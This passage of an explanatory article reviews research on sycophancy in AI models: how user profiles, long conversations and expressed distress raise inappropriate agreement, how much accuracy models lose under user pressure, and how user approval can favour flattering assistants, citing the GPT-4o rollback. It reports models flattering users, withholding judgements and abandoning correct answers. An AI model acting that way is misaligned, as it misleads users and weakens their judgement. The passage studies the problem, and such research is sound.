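An assistant's sycophancy also depends on information it receives after training. Many products insert a stored profile or earlier conversations before a user's message. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested the effect with 3,298 messages, each written for a particular fictional person and designed to elicit the model's agreement. They kept each message the same and varied the text before it.

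| Context before the message | Change in inappropriate agreement (points) |
|---|---|
| One-paragraph profile of the person | +6.97 |
| Profile, then a long conversation with that person | +3.53 |
| Profile, then a long conversation about science, maths and coding | +2.42 |
| Long personal conversation without a profile | +1.70 to +2.55 |
| Long conversation about science, maths and coding, without a profile | −1.45 |

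The long conversations ran to about 32,000 tokens. A profile of a different person had little effect, so the models weren't just reacting to having a profile. But a personal conversation increased agreement even when it came from someone else, which suggests that a social setting matters as well as the match with the user.

The profile increased inappropriate agreement in all 14 models, but by very different amounts, such as 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus and 21.4 points for GPT-4o Mini. On average, how users expressed themselves mattered more than the profile. Without a profile, the models agreed inappropriately with 34.2% of messages from users who seemed closed to disagreement and 14.0% of messages from users who seemed open to it.

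These figures measure how sensitive the models are to a clear, relevant profile. They don't estimate how often the problem occurs in products, where stored memories may be sparse or wrong. A developer could remove every biased label and still see more sycophancy after adding a memory feature, particularly if the training prompts contained no profiles. One remedy is to leave out the profile when a user needs a factual correction. That works for a question about the width of the Great Wall, but someone asking whether to change careers may need advice that fits their circumstances.

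A user's mood can have a similar effect. Li, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses*, gave seven models posts from two Reddit forums, one where people describe their conflicts and one where they share unpopular opinions. They first asked each model to comment on a post as someone else's, then sent the same text as the user's own message. When a model had judged the writer of a conflict post to be in the wrong, it withheld that judgement from the user in 27.7% to 46.3% of cases, depending on the model. Shifts in the other direction were rare.

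Part of that difference may come from the prompts, since only the first asked for an evaluation. The mood comparison doesn't have this problem, because the researchers changed only what the model knew about the user's feelings. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, this information raised sycophancy on the posts about conflicts by 17 to 25 points. Across the models, loneliness and distress generally had the largest effects. The models often became non-committal instead of openly agreeing, so a test that counts only explicit agreement would miss some of the change.

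### Accuracy and approval

Whether developers have a reason to keep an assistant agreeable depends on how people respond to it. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied advice about personal conflicts in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, published in *Science*. According to Naveed and Fain's summary in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), sycophantic advice made people more confident that they were in the right and less willing to repair the relationship. Naveed and Fain also count the paper among studies in which people trusted and preferred sycophantic answers that affected their judgement. If that's right, users' satisfaction may be a poor sign that the advice was good.

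Naveed and Fain compared an assistant's accuracy with users' approval of it. They used one model, GPT-5.4-mini, and changed only its system prompt. They instructed one version to put accuracy ahead of agreement while staying respectful, another to be mildly sycophantic, and a third to be strongly sycophantic. The baseline had no special instructions. They tested all four first on general knowledge, then on questions where a simulated user repeatedly argued for a wrong answer.

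| Version | General knowledge, no pressure | Accuracy under pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | 53.0% | 81.9% |
| Baseline | 54.3% | 59.6% |
| Mildly sycophantic | 53.6% | 44.7% |
| Strongly sycophantic | 53.6% | 8.7% |

The versions had about the same amount of knowledge but differed greatly in how well they stuck to correct answers. The baseline was already fairly sycophantic. For example, its feedback was usually more positive when the user claimed to like the work.

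In the first user study, 200 people each discussed three policy questions, such as whether a four-day working week should become standard, with one version. On a five-point scale, they rated the objective version below the baseline by 0.78 points for respect, 0.64 for satisfaction and 0.52 for trust. Opinions changed about equally often with every version, in roughly 37% of discussions. People more often ended up less confident after talking to the objective version (13.9% of discussions, compared with 3.6% for the baseline), although the overall evidence for a difference in confidence was borderline.

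In the second study, 198 people wrote two emails and revised them after feedback from one of the versions. Those who used the objective version added the most text, but a model graded the final emails about equally good in every group. Frank feedback therefore had no measurable benefit in this study to offset its less favourable ratings, though writing two short emails may have been too easy a task to reveal a benefit.

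Participants had little chance to notice that the objective version was more reliable, because the accuracy test and the discussions covered different questions and the policy questions had no agreed answers. The results therefore don't show that people knowingly prefer wrong answers. The instructions also changed both the assistant's tone and its willingness to disagree. If people mainly disliked the tone, a developer could make corrections warmer without making them less accurate. But if they disliked disagreement in any tone, accuracy and approval would conflict.

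The incentive is limited, because neither sycophantic version received significantly better ratings than the baseline. In this experiment, a developer would have lost approval by making the default assistant more objective, but would have gained no measurable approval by making it more flattering.

### Human preferences outside the training data

Users can still influence which assistant a developer releases when a model's labels replace human ones in training. Suppose a company trains two assistants entirely on AI feedback. One endorses users' false claims 5% of the time and gets an average satisfaction rating of 3.8 in an A/B test. The other endorses them 15% of the time and gets 4.4. If the company releases the assistant with the higher rating, human approval has selected for sycophancy even though neither assistant trained on a human label. This works like best-of-N sampling, but the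 company chooses between whole models instead of answers.

The same pressure can affect a system prompt, a default personality or a memory feature, none of which requires further training. After the rollback, OpenAI planned to let users choose between several default personalities and give feedback during a conversation. Some people will use these options to ask for blunt criticism, but others may choose the personality that agrees with them most. A company that refuses to offer such an agreeable personality might lose those users to a competitor, although none of these studies measured whether people switch products for this reason.

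User feedback can also work against sycophancy. OpenAI monitored feedback in the days after it released a GPT-4o update, and that feedback was among the signals that led the company to withdraw the update. People can evidently object to obvious flattery, even if they reward milder forms one answer at a time.

OpenAI's plan to favour long-term satisfaction could help if people come to regret following flattering advice. But some long-term measures can reward flattery, just as a thumbs-up can. If sycophantic advice makes people more dependent on an assistant, as the title of Cheng and colleagues' paper indicates, they may keep coming back whether or not the advice was good. A developer would learn more by checking later whether the advice had helped. It would also help to treat a poor result on a sycophancy test as a reason not to release a model, even if its first users liked it.
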